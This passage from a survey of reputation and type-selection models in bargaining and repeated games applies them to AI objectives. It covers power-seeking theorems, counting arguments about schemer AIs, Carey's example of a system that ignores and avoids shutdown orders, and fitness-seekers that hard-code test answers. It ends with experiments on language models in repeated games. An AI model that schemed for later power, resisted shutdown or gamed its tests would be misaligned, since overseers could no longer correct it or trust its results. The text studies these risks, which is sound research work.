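| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
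| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

### Why many insistent types lead to one division

When each side has only one insistent type, the modeller still determines the outcome by choosing those types. In the example, the normal players end up close to a division of 0.6 and 0.4 because of the types he chose. If each side's only insistent type demanded 0.7, neither player would concede at the start. Each normal player would expect 0.3, and delay would destroy the remaining 0.4, however rare the insistent types were.

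This freedom disappears if insistent types can make any demand on a fine grid. Player 1 can then demand just under half. Any incompatible demand by player 2 is greedier than his, so she concedes at once with probability close to 1 when insistent types are rare. She can secure nearly half in the same way, so the two split the surplus almost equally. If the players differ in patience, player *i* gets a share of *r*ⱼ/(*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ), where *r* is the discount rate. A player with a rate of 0.1 therefore gets two thirds against one with a rate of 0.2. If possible demands are one percentage point apart, each player's payoff falls short of this share by at most about two percentage points.

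The relative probabilities of the different demands and the order in which players make offers have no effect in this limit. In Rubinstein's (1982) standard model, where everyone knows that both players are normal, the timing of offers does affect the outcome. If one of two equally patient players takes ten seconds to make a counter-offer and the other takes five, the slower one gets a third of the surplus.

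Normal players in Fudenberg and Maskin's repeated games follow a plan because of what they expect the others to do later, and the modeller can vary those expectations. In bargaining, accepting an offer ends the game, so neither player can punish the other afterwards. Revealing oneself as normal without accepting doesn't create new possibilities for later play either. Abreu and Gul build on Myerson's (1991) argument that, when offers are frequent, a player known to be normal gives in almost immediately to one who might still be insistent. Both players therefore know what payoff to expect from each move.

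The modeller still has to assume that insistent types are inflexible. Abreu and Gul mention a type who demands some share but would accept 80 per cent of it. Player 2 could offer that much, and a normal player 1 might refuse because he could do better by revealing that he is normal. The bargaining procedure can then matter again. Abreu and Gul thought that a rich enough set of types might restore their result, but did not prove it.

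The two sides' probabilities of insistence must also be similar. Suppose that in the first example player 1 is insistent with probability 1 in 10,000 and player 2 with probability 1 in 100. By the same calculation, player 1 now concedes at once with probability 0.95, although his demand is more modest. If his probability of insistence remains the square of hers as both shrink, she gets her 0.7 in the limit.

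### Repeated games with contracts

*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) applies this reasoning to an infinitely repeated game. The players play the stage game while they bargain, and either can accept the other's offer at any time. An accepted offer becomes an enforceable contract for the rest of the game. If both players are certain to be normal, a folk theorem applies to all efficient payoffs. With a rich set of unusual types, the equilibrium payoffs converge to a single pair as those types become rare. The types may change their demands over time and react to the opponent's actions.

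The selected payoff pair is Nash's (1953) bargaining solution with threats. Each player first chooses a threat, which is the action he will take for as long as there is no agreement. The threats give the players disagreement payoffs *d*₁ and *d*₂, and the agreement is the feasible payoff pair (*u*₁, *u*₂) that maximises (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂). Each player chooses his threat to maximise his own final payoff.

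In the prisoner's dilemma, both players threaten to defect, so both disagreement payoffs are 1. Mutual cooperation gives a product of 4 × 4 = 16, while the coin toss that lets player 1 exploit player 2 half the time gives 4.5 × 1.5 = 6.75. The solution is therefore mutual cooperation, whereas Fudenberg and Maskin could support either outcome equally easily.

In the game of standards, the players get 3 and 1 if they match on A, and 1 and 3 if they match on B. Player 1 threatens to stay with A, and player 2 with B. Both get 0 until they agree, and the solution gives them 2 each. If player 2 instead got −1 from a mismatch, disagreement would be worse for her, and the solution would give 2.5 to player 1 and 1.5 to her.

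A player can secure nearly this payoff in any equilibrium by always demanding his share under Nash's solution and carrying out his threat until the other player signs. Contracts make this possible because the other player knows exactly what she will get if she accepts. Without contracts, two players who have both shown that they are normal are playing an ordinary repeated game with all its equilibria, and neither can promise the other a definite share of the future. Abreu and Pearce cite Chan (2000), who proved a folk theorem for repeated games without contracts in which one player may be an unusual type.

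Their result depends on the strong assumption that every unusual player announces his true type at the start, while normal players may lie. Player 2 therefore knows that her opponent is either normal or the type he announced. This rules out the alter egos of Evans and Thomas, who pass for cooperative types until they start to punish. Both players must also discount at the same rate, and the type who uses the simple strategy must be possible. In a later article, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) offer another foundation for the same solution, based on a suggestion about equilibrium selection that Nash made but did not pursue.

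The class of types can also matter in bargaining over a fixed sum. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning 2016) studies players who don't know when a deadline will arrive. If the unusual types stick to fixed demands, the outcome converges to the Nash bargaining solution, however impatient each player is. But if those types can follow more complex plans, the outcome converges to a different solution.

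### A guaranteed share for a player who announces his demand

The modeller can also let the players choose their own commitments. In Kambe's (1994) model, which Abreu and Gul discuss, each player makes whatever demand they like and then, with a small probability, becomes unable to accept less. If these probabilities shrink at the same rate, the division is the same as with a rich set of insistent types.

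Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, keeps the idea of an announced commitment but drops the assumption of equilibrium, as Watson and Battigalli did for repeated games. Player 1 announces a path of demands, which may change over time. Player 2 may believe anything about him, as long as she thinks there is a probability of at least ε that he will stick to the announcement, and she responds as well as possible to what she believes. The largest share that player 1 can guarantee himself is

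1/(1 − ln ε).

This is 30 per cent of the surplus if ε is 1 in 10, 13 per cent if it is 1 in 1,000 and 7 per cent if it is 1 in a million. To secure this share, player 1 must demand it plus compensation for any delay.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and both players discount at 0.1 per month. Player 1 starts by demanding 0.178 of the surplus and raises his demand by 10 per cent a month, compounded continuously, until he demands all of it after 17.2 months. By waiting, player 2 loses 0.1 of the surplus per month, partly through discounting and partly because his demand rises. She will wait only if she expects him to give way soon enough to make up for this loss. The most he could give her is the entire surplus, which at the start is 0.178 more than she would get by accepting. She must therefore expect him to give way at a rate of at least 0.1/0.178, or 0.56 per month. This minimum rate falls as his demand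 grows, reaching 0.1 when he demands the entire surplus.

These rates add up to 4.6 over the 17.2 months. A player who gave way at these rates would hold out to the end with probability e^−4.6, or about 0.01. Player 2 put at least that probability on his being committed to the announcement, so by then she must be certain that he is, and she accepts. If she accepts earlier, his demand is lower but he has waited less, and its present value is still 0.178. A higher opening demand would reach the entire surplus before she had to be certain, so it guarantees him less.

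The modeller no longer has to choose a list of types, an equilibrium or the exact probabilities, but Wolitzky predicts much less than Abreu and Gul. When both players can announce commitments, each can guarantee himself close to 17.8 per cent in this example. The theory doesn't determine what happens to the other 64 per cent, and delay may destroy part of it. The result assumes that any announcement, however strange, is credible with a probability of at least ε.

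### Types that could survive evolution

None of these models explains why anyone is insistent. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, address this by asking which populations are evolutionarily stable, meaning that no small group of newcomers with different behaviour can do better than the existing members. They assume that rational players' more sophisticated behaviour reduces their payoffs by an amount that can be arbitrarily small.

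A purely rational population can be unstable if being rational lowers a player's payoff even slightly. Suppose everyone is rational and equally patient, and all pairs split the surplus equally. A newcomer who always demands half and never accepts less gets the same share without the reduction in payoff, so his type spreads. Once everyone is like him, a player who insists on 0.6 of the surplus never reaches an agreement, and one who asks for 0.4 gets less than half. A rational player gets at most half, minus the reduction, so this population is stable.

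A population can also contain unequal demands that add up to the whole surplus. Suppose 40 per cent of its members insist on 0.7 and the rest ask for 0.3, and that two modest players split the surplus equally. Both types then average 0.42, while a newcomer who insists on half averages only 0.36 and so can't spread. A rational player who demands 0.7, but concedes to anyone who insists on the same, averages 0.54 before costs, so rational players can spread if rationality costs less than 0.12.

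An evolutionary model thus uses selection, rather than the modeller's judgement about plausibility, to determine which types survive. But the modeller must still specify the fitness penalty for being rational and which newcomers can appear. Without rational newcomers, both of the insistent populations above would be stable against the others considered, and which of them existed would depend on history.

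Some experimental evidence supports modest types. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) implemented Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory and found that subjects imitated the insistent types that the experiment had introduced. It also found evidence of complementary types, whose opening demands already conceded what the insistent types demanded.

### When stubborn players choose their demands

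An insistent type in Abreu and Gul's model makes no choices. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) lets a stubborn player choose his opening demand to get as much as he can, though he still can't concede. Each player knows from the start whether he is stubborn, and both state their demands simultaneously. This change restores a folk theorem. As stubborn players become rare, equally patient players can each get any payoff between 0 and 1/2 in a symmetric equilibrium, and asymmetric equilibria allow any division of the surplus.

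Suppose the chance that a player is stubborn is 0.01. In one equilibrium, stubborn players demand 0.2 and normal players demand 0.803. A normal player who meets a stubborn one concedes at once and gets 0.8. Two normal players wait for each other to concede, and the delay leaves each with 0.197. Both types therefore expect about 0.203, and delay destroys almost 60 per cent of the surplus. The modeller can replace 0.2 with nearly any number below 1/2 by choosing other demands.

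Stubborn players demand less than normal players here, because a deadlock hurts them more than it hurts someone who can still back down. Normal players gain nothing by imitating them, since a normal player who demanded 0.2 would also expect a payoff of 0.203.

In Abreu and Gul's model, either player could escape this outcome by demanding half, because an insistent type might make the same demand. In Sanktjohanser's equilibrium, nobody demands half, so the modeller can choose what players believe about someone who does. They believe he is certainly normal and refuse to concede. Beliefs of this kind would have made Fudenberg and Maskin's Theorem 4 false, but here they support multiple equilibria. If players had to allow some chance of stubbornness after every unexpected demand, the only symmetric equilibrium in which both types behave alike would be an equal split.

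A weakness of this example is that players can't revise their demands. If they could, two players who had both revealed that they are normal might agree on an equal split, and Sanktjohanser notes that such an equilibrium exists. But the folk theorem doesn't depend on players revealing their types, because any payoff between 0 and 1/2 is also possible in equilibria where both types randomise over the same two demands.

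Adding a single inflexible type who always demands half removes this multiplicity. In every equilibrium where the flexible types behave alike, payoffs converge to 1/2 as unusual players become rare. An inflexible type with a different demand rules out fewer payoffs. If he insists on 0.8, every payoff between 0.2 and 0.5 remains possible in the limit. Abreu and Gul's sharp prediction therefore requires an inflexible type who insists on roughly the right demand without having chosen it.

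Stubbornness may not be rare in practice. In the example with demands of 0.6 and 0.7, where each player is insistent with a probability of 0.01, players never agree only when both are insistent, which happens once in 10,000 negotiations. Sanktjohanser cites eBay data in which a significant portion of negotiations end in disagreement after a delay. Send and Serena (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis of Stubborn Bargaining*, analysed millions of eBay negotiations and found that sellers who had repeated their asking price before were more likely to do so again. This suggests that stubbornness is partly a lasting trait, which is how these models treat it. When stubborn players are very common, most of the multiplicity in Sanktjohanser's model disappears too, and symmetric equilibria lead either to an equal split or to almost complete deadlock.

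Kambe's players also choose their demands, but they don't yet know whether they will be able to back down. Sanktjohanser shows that this difference can decide the outcome. Suppose each player knows only his own chance of being stubborn, and that his demand can't reveal what he doesn't know himself. If some players are certain that they can concede, the multiplicity remains. If everyone has at least a small doubt, the only symmetric equilibrium in which all players behave alike is an equal split. A modeller must therefore justify an assumption about what negotiators know about themselves. A union's leaders may be unsure how long their members will stay on strike, while a prime minister who has publicly drawn red lines may know quite well what the consequences of abandoning them would be.

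## Symmetry and simplicity priors over an AI system's objectives

A modeller can ask a union's leaders what would happen if they gave way in a strike, but it is harder to find out what an AI system is trying to achieve. Developers shape its objective through training rather than writing it down, so they have no list of the objectives it might have ended up with. Some researchers use a general principle instead, such as treating all objectives alike or giving simpler ones more weight. The answer can still depend on how the modeller describes the possible objectives, even though a principle seems to leave him less freedom to choose types than Fudenberg and Maskin had.

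### Rearranging the rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent with an unknown objective in a known environment. The environment is a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent between them. The objective is a reward function, which gives each state a number, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as possible over time.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room, where it can stay at A or B forever. These three outcomes have rewards of 3, 1 and 0 in some order, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward.

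| Shutdown | Place A | Place B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Shut down |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Shut down |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Enter the room |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |

Entering the room is best in four of the six cases, and it must be best in at least half of them whatever the three numbers are. In any case where shutting down is strictly best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and place A makes entering the room best. The swap never turns two different cases into the same one, so entering the room is best in at least as many cases as shutting down is strictly best. Turner and colleagues extend this argument to larger environments in which the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, with some conditions on how else the agent can reach them. They conclude that for most reward functions, an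 agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown.

They define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of the best the agent can achieve from there. If each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the room has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. An agent with more options usually has more power, but seeking power isn't always optimal. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of the reward functions.

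The majority can be much larger than in the example. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raise the guaranteed share from a half to three quarters in one small environment. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes dying immediately optimal in the video game Pac-Man.

### From a count to a prediction

"Most" here refers to a count of rearrangements, and Turner and colleagues point out that some rearrangements may be more likely than others. If the modeller's prior treats all states alike, the count is also a probability, and the agent in the example enters the room with probability 2/3. But if training has a 90 per cent chance of giving shutdown the highest reward, the agent shuts down with probability 0.9, even though four of the six rearrangements still favour the room.

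The theorems also concern optimal behaviour, but training rarely produces an optimal agent. Turner and colleagues add that agents in real tasks often can't observe the whole environment, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about how the agent could have turned out. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if someone swapped these values. If he could also blackmail or murder her, which he values at −150 and −500, some crime would be his favourite option in 18 of the 24 rearrangements. But the extra crimes hardly raise the chance that he would have grown up to be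 a criminal, because people don't acquire their values at random as they grow up. Thorstad thinks the same is true of AI systems in training, even if the training is far from perfect.

The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a group of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has four states and the agent can stay in any of them, there are now six places to stay, and the highest reward is in Dreamland in two thirds of the rearrangements. By the same reasoning that led us to expect the agent to avoid shutdown, we should now expect it to incapacitate itself by entering Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see hardly any difference between Dreamland's states and would value them all alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply,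 but anyone who accepts it can no longer predict behaviour by counting states.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but warns that it may predict little, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about the agent's final goals. The claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

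### Counting schemers

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers only objectives that would lead a system to perform well in training. He calls a system a schemer if it performs well in order to gain power later. A schemer resembles the normal player who imitates a grim cooperator until the endgame, and its good performance doesn't distinguish it from a system with the intended objective.

Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during each training episode. To perform well without scheming, it has to value the coins, something that closely accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. Any of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins now, as long as performing well helps it gain power later. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training. Carlsmith calls the inference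 from this to the conclusion that training will probably produce a schemer the strict counting argument.

Carlsmith himself hesitates to draw this conclusion. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a man who prefers Mexican food may still go to a Mexican restaurant. Training may similarly favour one kind of system even if there are many more of the other. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, a hundred steps of training could overcome that majority if each step could halve the number of remaining goals, and a large training run has far more than a hundred steps.

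He gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, in which scheming should be taken seriously because there are many routes to it, unless there is a strong reason why training would avoid it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed system somewhat better than humans, trained with the standard methods of 2023.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put it at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. They object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. One of their examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers after training on only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A function that fits these 992 can give any answers to the rest, and nearly all such functions do no better on new problems than guessing at random among the 19,999 possible sums. By the counting argument,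 training should have produced one of these functions, but in practice such networks learn to add.

Networks can represent the bad solutions too. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on everything else. On new data, these networks were right less than 53 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A network trained in the ordinary way was right 98.5 per cent of the time. Belrose and Pope conclude that giving every possibility the same probability is a mistake, since the result depends on how one divides the possibilities, as it does in Dreamland.

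Some commenters on their essay replied that one should count a network's parameter settings instead of the functions it could compute. Suppose 20 bits determine what a network does. If 5 of them are enough to specify a rule, the other 15 can take any value, so 32,768 settings produce that rule. Only 32 settings produce a rule that takes 15 bits to specify. The simpler rule is 1,024 times as common among the settings, and if addition is simpler than a long list of arbitrary answers, this count correctly predicts that networks generalise.

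The corrected count could still favour schemers. One commenter argued that a design that pursues whatever goal chance has put in a certain place is simple to specify, and that nearly all the goals it could end up with are unwanted. Another wondered what counting adds once simplicity provides the weights. But scheming requires extra reasoning, because the system has to work out that it should perform well for now and when to stop. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs any advantage of a simpler goal.

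The dispute continued in 2026 with *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, which describes the counting argument as applying only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Belrose and Pope's addition example shows that training can provide such a reason for some tasks. Whether it does so for objectives depends on which objectives training favours, and counting alone cannot show that.

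### Weighting programs by length

A modeller could extend the 20-bit example to every possible program by giving each program of *n* bits a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. The types would then include every plan a computer can carry out, as in Anderlini and Sabourian's work, and the modeller would not have to choose each type's probability separately.

Such a list is very long but may still omit the other player's actual plan. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied infinitely repeated games in which each player starts with his own beliefs about the other's strategy. They showed that if each gives positive probability to the strategy the other really follows, the players eventually predict each other accurately, and their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Game theorists say that such beliefs contain a grain of truth. Models with a common prior meet this condition automatically, because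 the modeller puts every player's real type on the list. People who deal with an unfamiliar AI system can't be sure that its real type is on theirs.

Nachbar (1997) showed that it is hard for broad and even-handed beliefs to contain a grain of truth. In many repeated games, if players can learn to predict a rich enough set of strategies, their own best replies are outside that set. Suppose two players of matching pennies care only about the current round, never randomise, and always play a best reply to what they expect. If each gives the other's plan positive probability, each will eventually be almost certain of the other's next move. The first player will then try to match it and the second will try to avoid a match, but they can't both succeed. So at least one of them must have given the other's plan zero probability.

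Allowing every computer program as a type doesn't solve this. A player who considers all programs has to predict what each would do, including those that never produce an answer, and no ordinary program can do this in general. His own plan is therefore too complicated to be one of those programs, and an equally sophisticated opponent would not consider it.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gets round the difficulty by giving programs access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will show heads with a probability above 1/2, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. A fixed answer of either yes or no would be wrong. The oracle instead answers yes or no with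 equal probability, so the program shows heads with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the definition allows a random answer in that borderline case.

With such an oracle, the list can contain every computable plan and the best replies of players whose beliefs cover the whole list, provided a program can approximate their prior from below. Each player's beliefs then contain a grain of truth even if the others are just as sophisticated. Wyeth and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend the solution to a wider range of games, including ones whose rules the players don't know. The players' strategies are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually stop changing, although it may never be possible to tell that they have stopped. Wyeth and colleagues also construct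 an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

A grain of truth helps players predict one another's play, but it doesn't determine how they will treat each other. In Kalai and Lehrer's model, players approach a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, and by the folk theorem such equilibria can give nearly any individually rational payoff. The players' initial beliefs influence which equilibrium they approach.

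### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the language. Theorists fix the language by choosing a reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes the length of every description by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can simulate another using a translation program. When the goal is only to predict a sequence, enough data will outweigh this difference.

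Training data can't remove the effect of the choice of description language if two objectives lead to the same behaviour in training, because Bayes' rule then leaves their prior odds unchanged. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe an objective halves its prior probability. If the intended objective takes 30 bits in one language and a schemer's objective takes 20, the schemer's objective starts out 1,024 times as likely. In another language, which has a short expression for what users want, the intended objective takes only 15 bits while the schemer's still takes 20, so the intended objective starts out 32 times as likely. Carlsmith therefore prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters a network needs, which avoids choosing a language but leaves open exactly how to measure that number.

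The choice of reference machine also matters when an agent decides what to observe. AIXI, a theoretical agent introduced by Hutter (2000), considers every computable environment, weights each by simplicity and maximises its expected reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that AIXI behaves very badly forever with some reference machines.

For example, suppose the agent earns 0.5 per period from one action and could earn 1 from another. Its reference machine gives a very short description to a world in which trying the second action reduces the agent's reward to zero from then on. If the agent gives this world a probability of 0.6, it expects only 0.4 per period from switching, so it never switches. It also never discovers that the punishment doesn't exist, because both worlds look the same until it tries the second action. Leike and Hutter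 show that a suitable machine can make the agent follow any computable plan, as long as the plan's expected reward stays above some small amount.

The imaginary world works like Evans and Thomas's alter egos, which look cooperative until the other player departs from her usual behaviour and then punish her for ever. In both cases, the threat of punishment deters the experiment that would show whether the threat is real. A modeller who can choose the reference machine can therefore choose the agent's plan almost as freely as Fudenberg and Maskin choose a target payoff.

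Researchers had also proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its performance in all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI scores close to the minimum on some machines, and that any computable plan can score close to the maximum on a suitable machine. They therefore conclude that earlier results presenting AIXI as optimal hold only relative to a particular machine.

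One remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. In the example, the agent would soon try the second action and discover that it is harmless. People who are unsure about an AI system's objective could also explore, by giving it opportunities to misbehave. But some of the traps they worry about may be real, and if an experiment let a schemer gain power, they might be unable to run another.

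### A family that leaves out the truth

A designer can choose a family of objectives with a few unknown parameters instead of considering all objectives. Assistance games use such a family, but in these models the AI system tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them, so the person has the hidden type and the system has the prior. The models therefore don't give the probability that a system has a bad objective. They do show what can go wrong when the list of types leaves out the true one.

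Designers hoped that an uncertain system would accept being switched off, because a person who orders it to shut down probably has a reason. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this may fail if the family contains a mistake. In its example, the system can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky one whose value depends on her preferences. Two kinds of preferences are equally likely, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the system's description of them.

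| The person's preferences | True value of the risky action | Value according to the faulty system |
|---|---|---|
| First kind | 2 | 2 |
| Second kind | −50 | 54 |

A faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because it believes the action is worth more than 1 to her in either case. With probability 0.05 the system is faulty and her preferences are of the second kind, and this case contributes −2.5 to her expected payoff. She can never earn more than 2, so she would do better without the system.

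Suppose she can order the system to shut down before the risky action does any harm, and shutting down is worth 0 to her. The faulty system ignores this order too, because it thinks that continuing is worth 2 or 54. Her orders may change its beliefs about which kind of preferences she has, but it gives a value of −50 zero probability, which Bayes' rule can't raise. Earlier theorems guaranteed that a system would do no harm by departing from a person's instructions, but they assumed that it would draw the right conclusions about her preferences.

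Carey then supposes that the designers program the system to obey any order to shut down. The person can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system ignores her, which gives her a payoff of 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty system will avoid receiving the order if it can, and her expected payoff then becomes negative again. The designers could try to make the system indifferent by giving it the same payoff for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. This works if avoiding the order slightly lowers the system's payoff, but fails if avoiding it raises the payoff by even a tiny amount.

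Testing the system's model of the person doesn't always reveal the mistake. In another of Carey's examples, a system watches the person for a trial period and takes over only if it has predicted her actions accurately. She always picks the better of two actions, but the system models them as a single action. It therefore predicts her perfectly, passes the test, and then takes the worse action every time.

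A designer might respond by adding more possible preferences to the family. Carey argues that it is impractical to reason about every possible world and every possible set of values, and that the approximations designers would need could contain errors. Even if it were practical, the designer would still have to weight the possibilities, which again requires choosing a reference machine. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that designers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. His aim resembles that of Fudenberg and Levine, whose guarantee needs only one type to be possible and holds whatever other types are on the list. The system must also have no reason to remove or avoid the module, and Carey leaves the module's design open.

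Later work examines a related mistake, a wrong assumption about how people's behaviour reflects what they want. Suppose a person takes a reward of 1 now over 1.5 next year because she counts next year's rewards at half their value. A system that assumes she counts them at 90 per cent would conclude that the later reward is worth less than 1.12 to her before discounting. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, under the standard models of behaviour, a system must get both this discount rate and the effects of her actions exactly right to be sure of learning preferences that lead to the same best decisions as hers. Small errors presumably lead to similar but not identical decisions.

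Two papers examine how large the resulting errors can be. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) calls a model of behaviour robust to a particular mistake if, despite the mistake, the system is certain to learn preferences within a chosen distance of the true ones. The distance has to reflect how differently the system would act, because two reward functions with similar numbers can lead to very different behaviour, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. The definition also assumes that the person's true preferences are among those the system considers, so it doesn't cover a system like Carey's, which has left them out.

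## Estimating an AI system's type from its training and behaviour

Counting arguments and simplicity priors leave out most of what people know about a particular AI system. Its developers know how they trained it and can observe how it behaves. A modeller could use this evidence to decide which types to include and how much weight to give each.

### What training selects for

The behavioural selection model starts from the training process. Training strengthens whatever patterns of reasoning lead to rewarded behaviour, so the model asks which motivations would be best at getting themselves selected. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from an AI safety organisation, describes three families:

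- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads closely to selection, such as reward.
- Schemers seek selection because it will help them gain power later.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives that together produce the rewarded behaviour, such as flattering the user and hard-coding the answers to faulty tests.

The list isn't exhaustive, and each family contains further types. One fitness-seeker might want as much reward as possible over a whole training episode, while another wants only the discounted reward that follows its current action. The two behave identically if developers give a single reward at the end of each episode, but they can behave differently if rewards arrive along the way. Suppose one action earns 2 now, another earns 3 on the next step, and the second type halves the value of rewards that arrive one step later. The first type chooses the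 3, while the second chooses the 2 because the later reward is worth only 1.5 to it.

Training separates types that behave differently. Suppose one type always takes the rewarded action and another takes it 99 per cent of the time. After 1,000 rewarded actions in a row, the odds of the second type relative to the first fall by a factor of about 23,000 under Bayes' rule. But the best fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges all behave almost equally well in training, so training barely changes their relative odds.

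Redwood Research uses the term "implicit priors" for whatever decides between fitness-seekers, schemers and AIs with a patchwork of motives. Training may favour the first two because each has a single goal that applies everywhere. But training never uses the part of a schemer's reasoning that determines when to stop performing well, so that part may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. This is a reason to give schemers less weight, but it doesn't establish how much less.

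The choice between types matters because they can act very differently after training. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, gives the example of AI systems that exploit flaws in their tests to get a higher score. If a system does this because it wants reward, a more capable version might find drastic new ways to get it, whereas a system that has only learned narrow habits probably won't pursue such strategies in unfamiliar situations.

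The post also concedes that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of an AI system's motivations. Motivations may also change during deployment as systems gain better memory and communicate with one another, much as culture has shaped what people want. Most of the game-theoretic models fix a player's type before play begins. Benoît and Krishna's model is closer to this case because its players may become "senile" near the end, and this late change of type made nearly every outcome possible.

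### Language models in repeated games

Researchers can observe types directly in repeated games, because theory predicts how some types would play. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other language models play ten-round games of known length. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0.

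One opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, and this hardly changed when the researchers varied the wording, labels or cover story. GPT-4 thus played like a grim cooperator, but a normal player could have done the same, because defecting against an opponent who will cooperate whatever happens earns 10 per round, while cooperating earns only 8.

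When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance what its opponent would do, it defected in all ten rounds, whereas a grim cooperator would have started by cooperating. When they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to forgive defections. This hint may have changed GPT-4's expectations about its opponent rather than its goals, but we can't tell which from its choices alone.

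*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes seven tournaments between language models and standard strategies such as tit for tat. Matches ended at random, and the models were told the chance of this. Each player's payoff was 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defected alone got 5. With these payoffs, cooperating against a grim cooperator is at least as good as defecting only if the match continues with a probability of at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

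| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini changed its play as the theory predicts for a normal player. GPT-4o mini looks like an unconditional cooperator in the last row, but in the tournament with the longest matches it cooperated only 16 per cent of the time after an opponent had exploited it. When most matches end after a single round, a player who retaliates is hard to tell from one who never does.

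The tournaments also show how selection can change a population. After each phase, successful strategies received more copies. When each match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini died out. When the chance was 10 per cent, GPT-4o mini grew from 2 to 3 while Gemini stayed at 2. A modeller who based a prior on the surviving population would need to know how long its matches had lasted. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

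### Whether models defect in a known last round

Experimenters can test whether a model uses backward induction only if they tell it when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) contains a correction on this point. Its models cooperated about 90 per cent of the time up to round 15, and the first version compared this with the constant defection that backward induction predicts. But nobody had told the models that the game would stop by then, and cooperation can be part of an equilibrium for a player who expects the game to continue.

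The largest set of results for games of stated length is in Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models in 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices by six models, averaged over the prisoner's dilemma and other games of cooperation.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
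|---|---|---|---|---|
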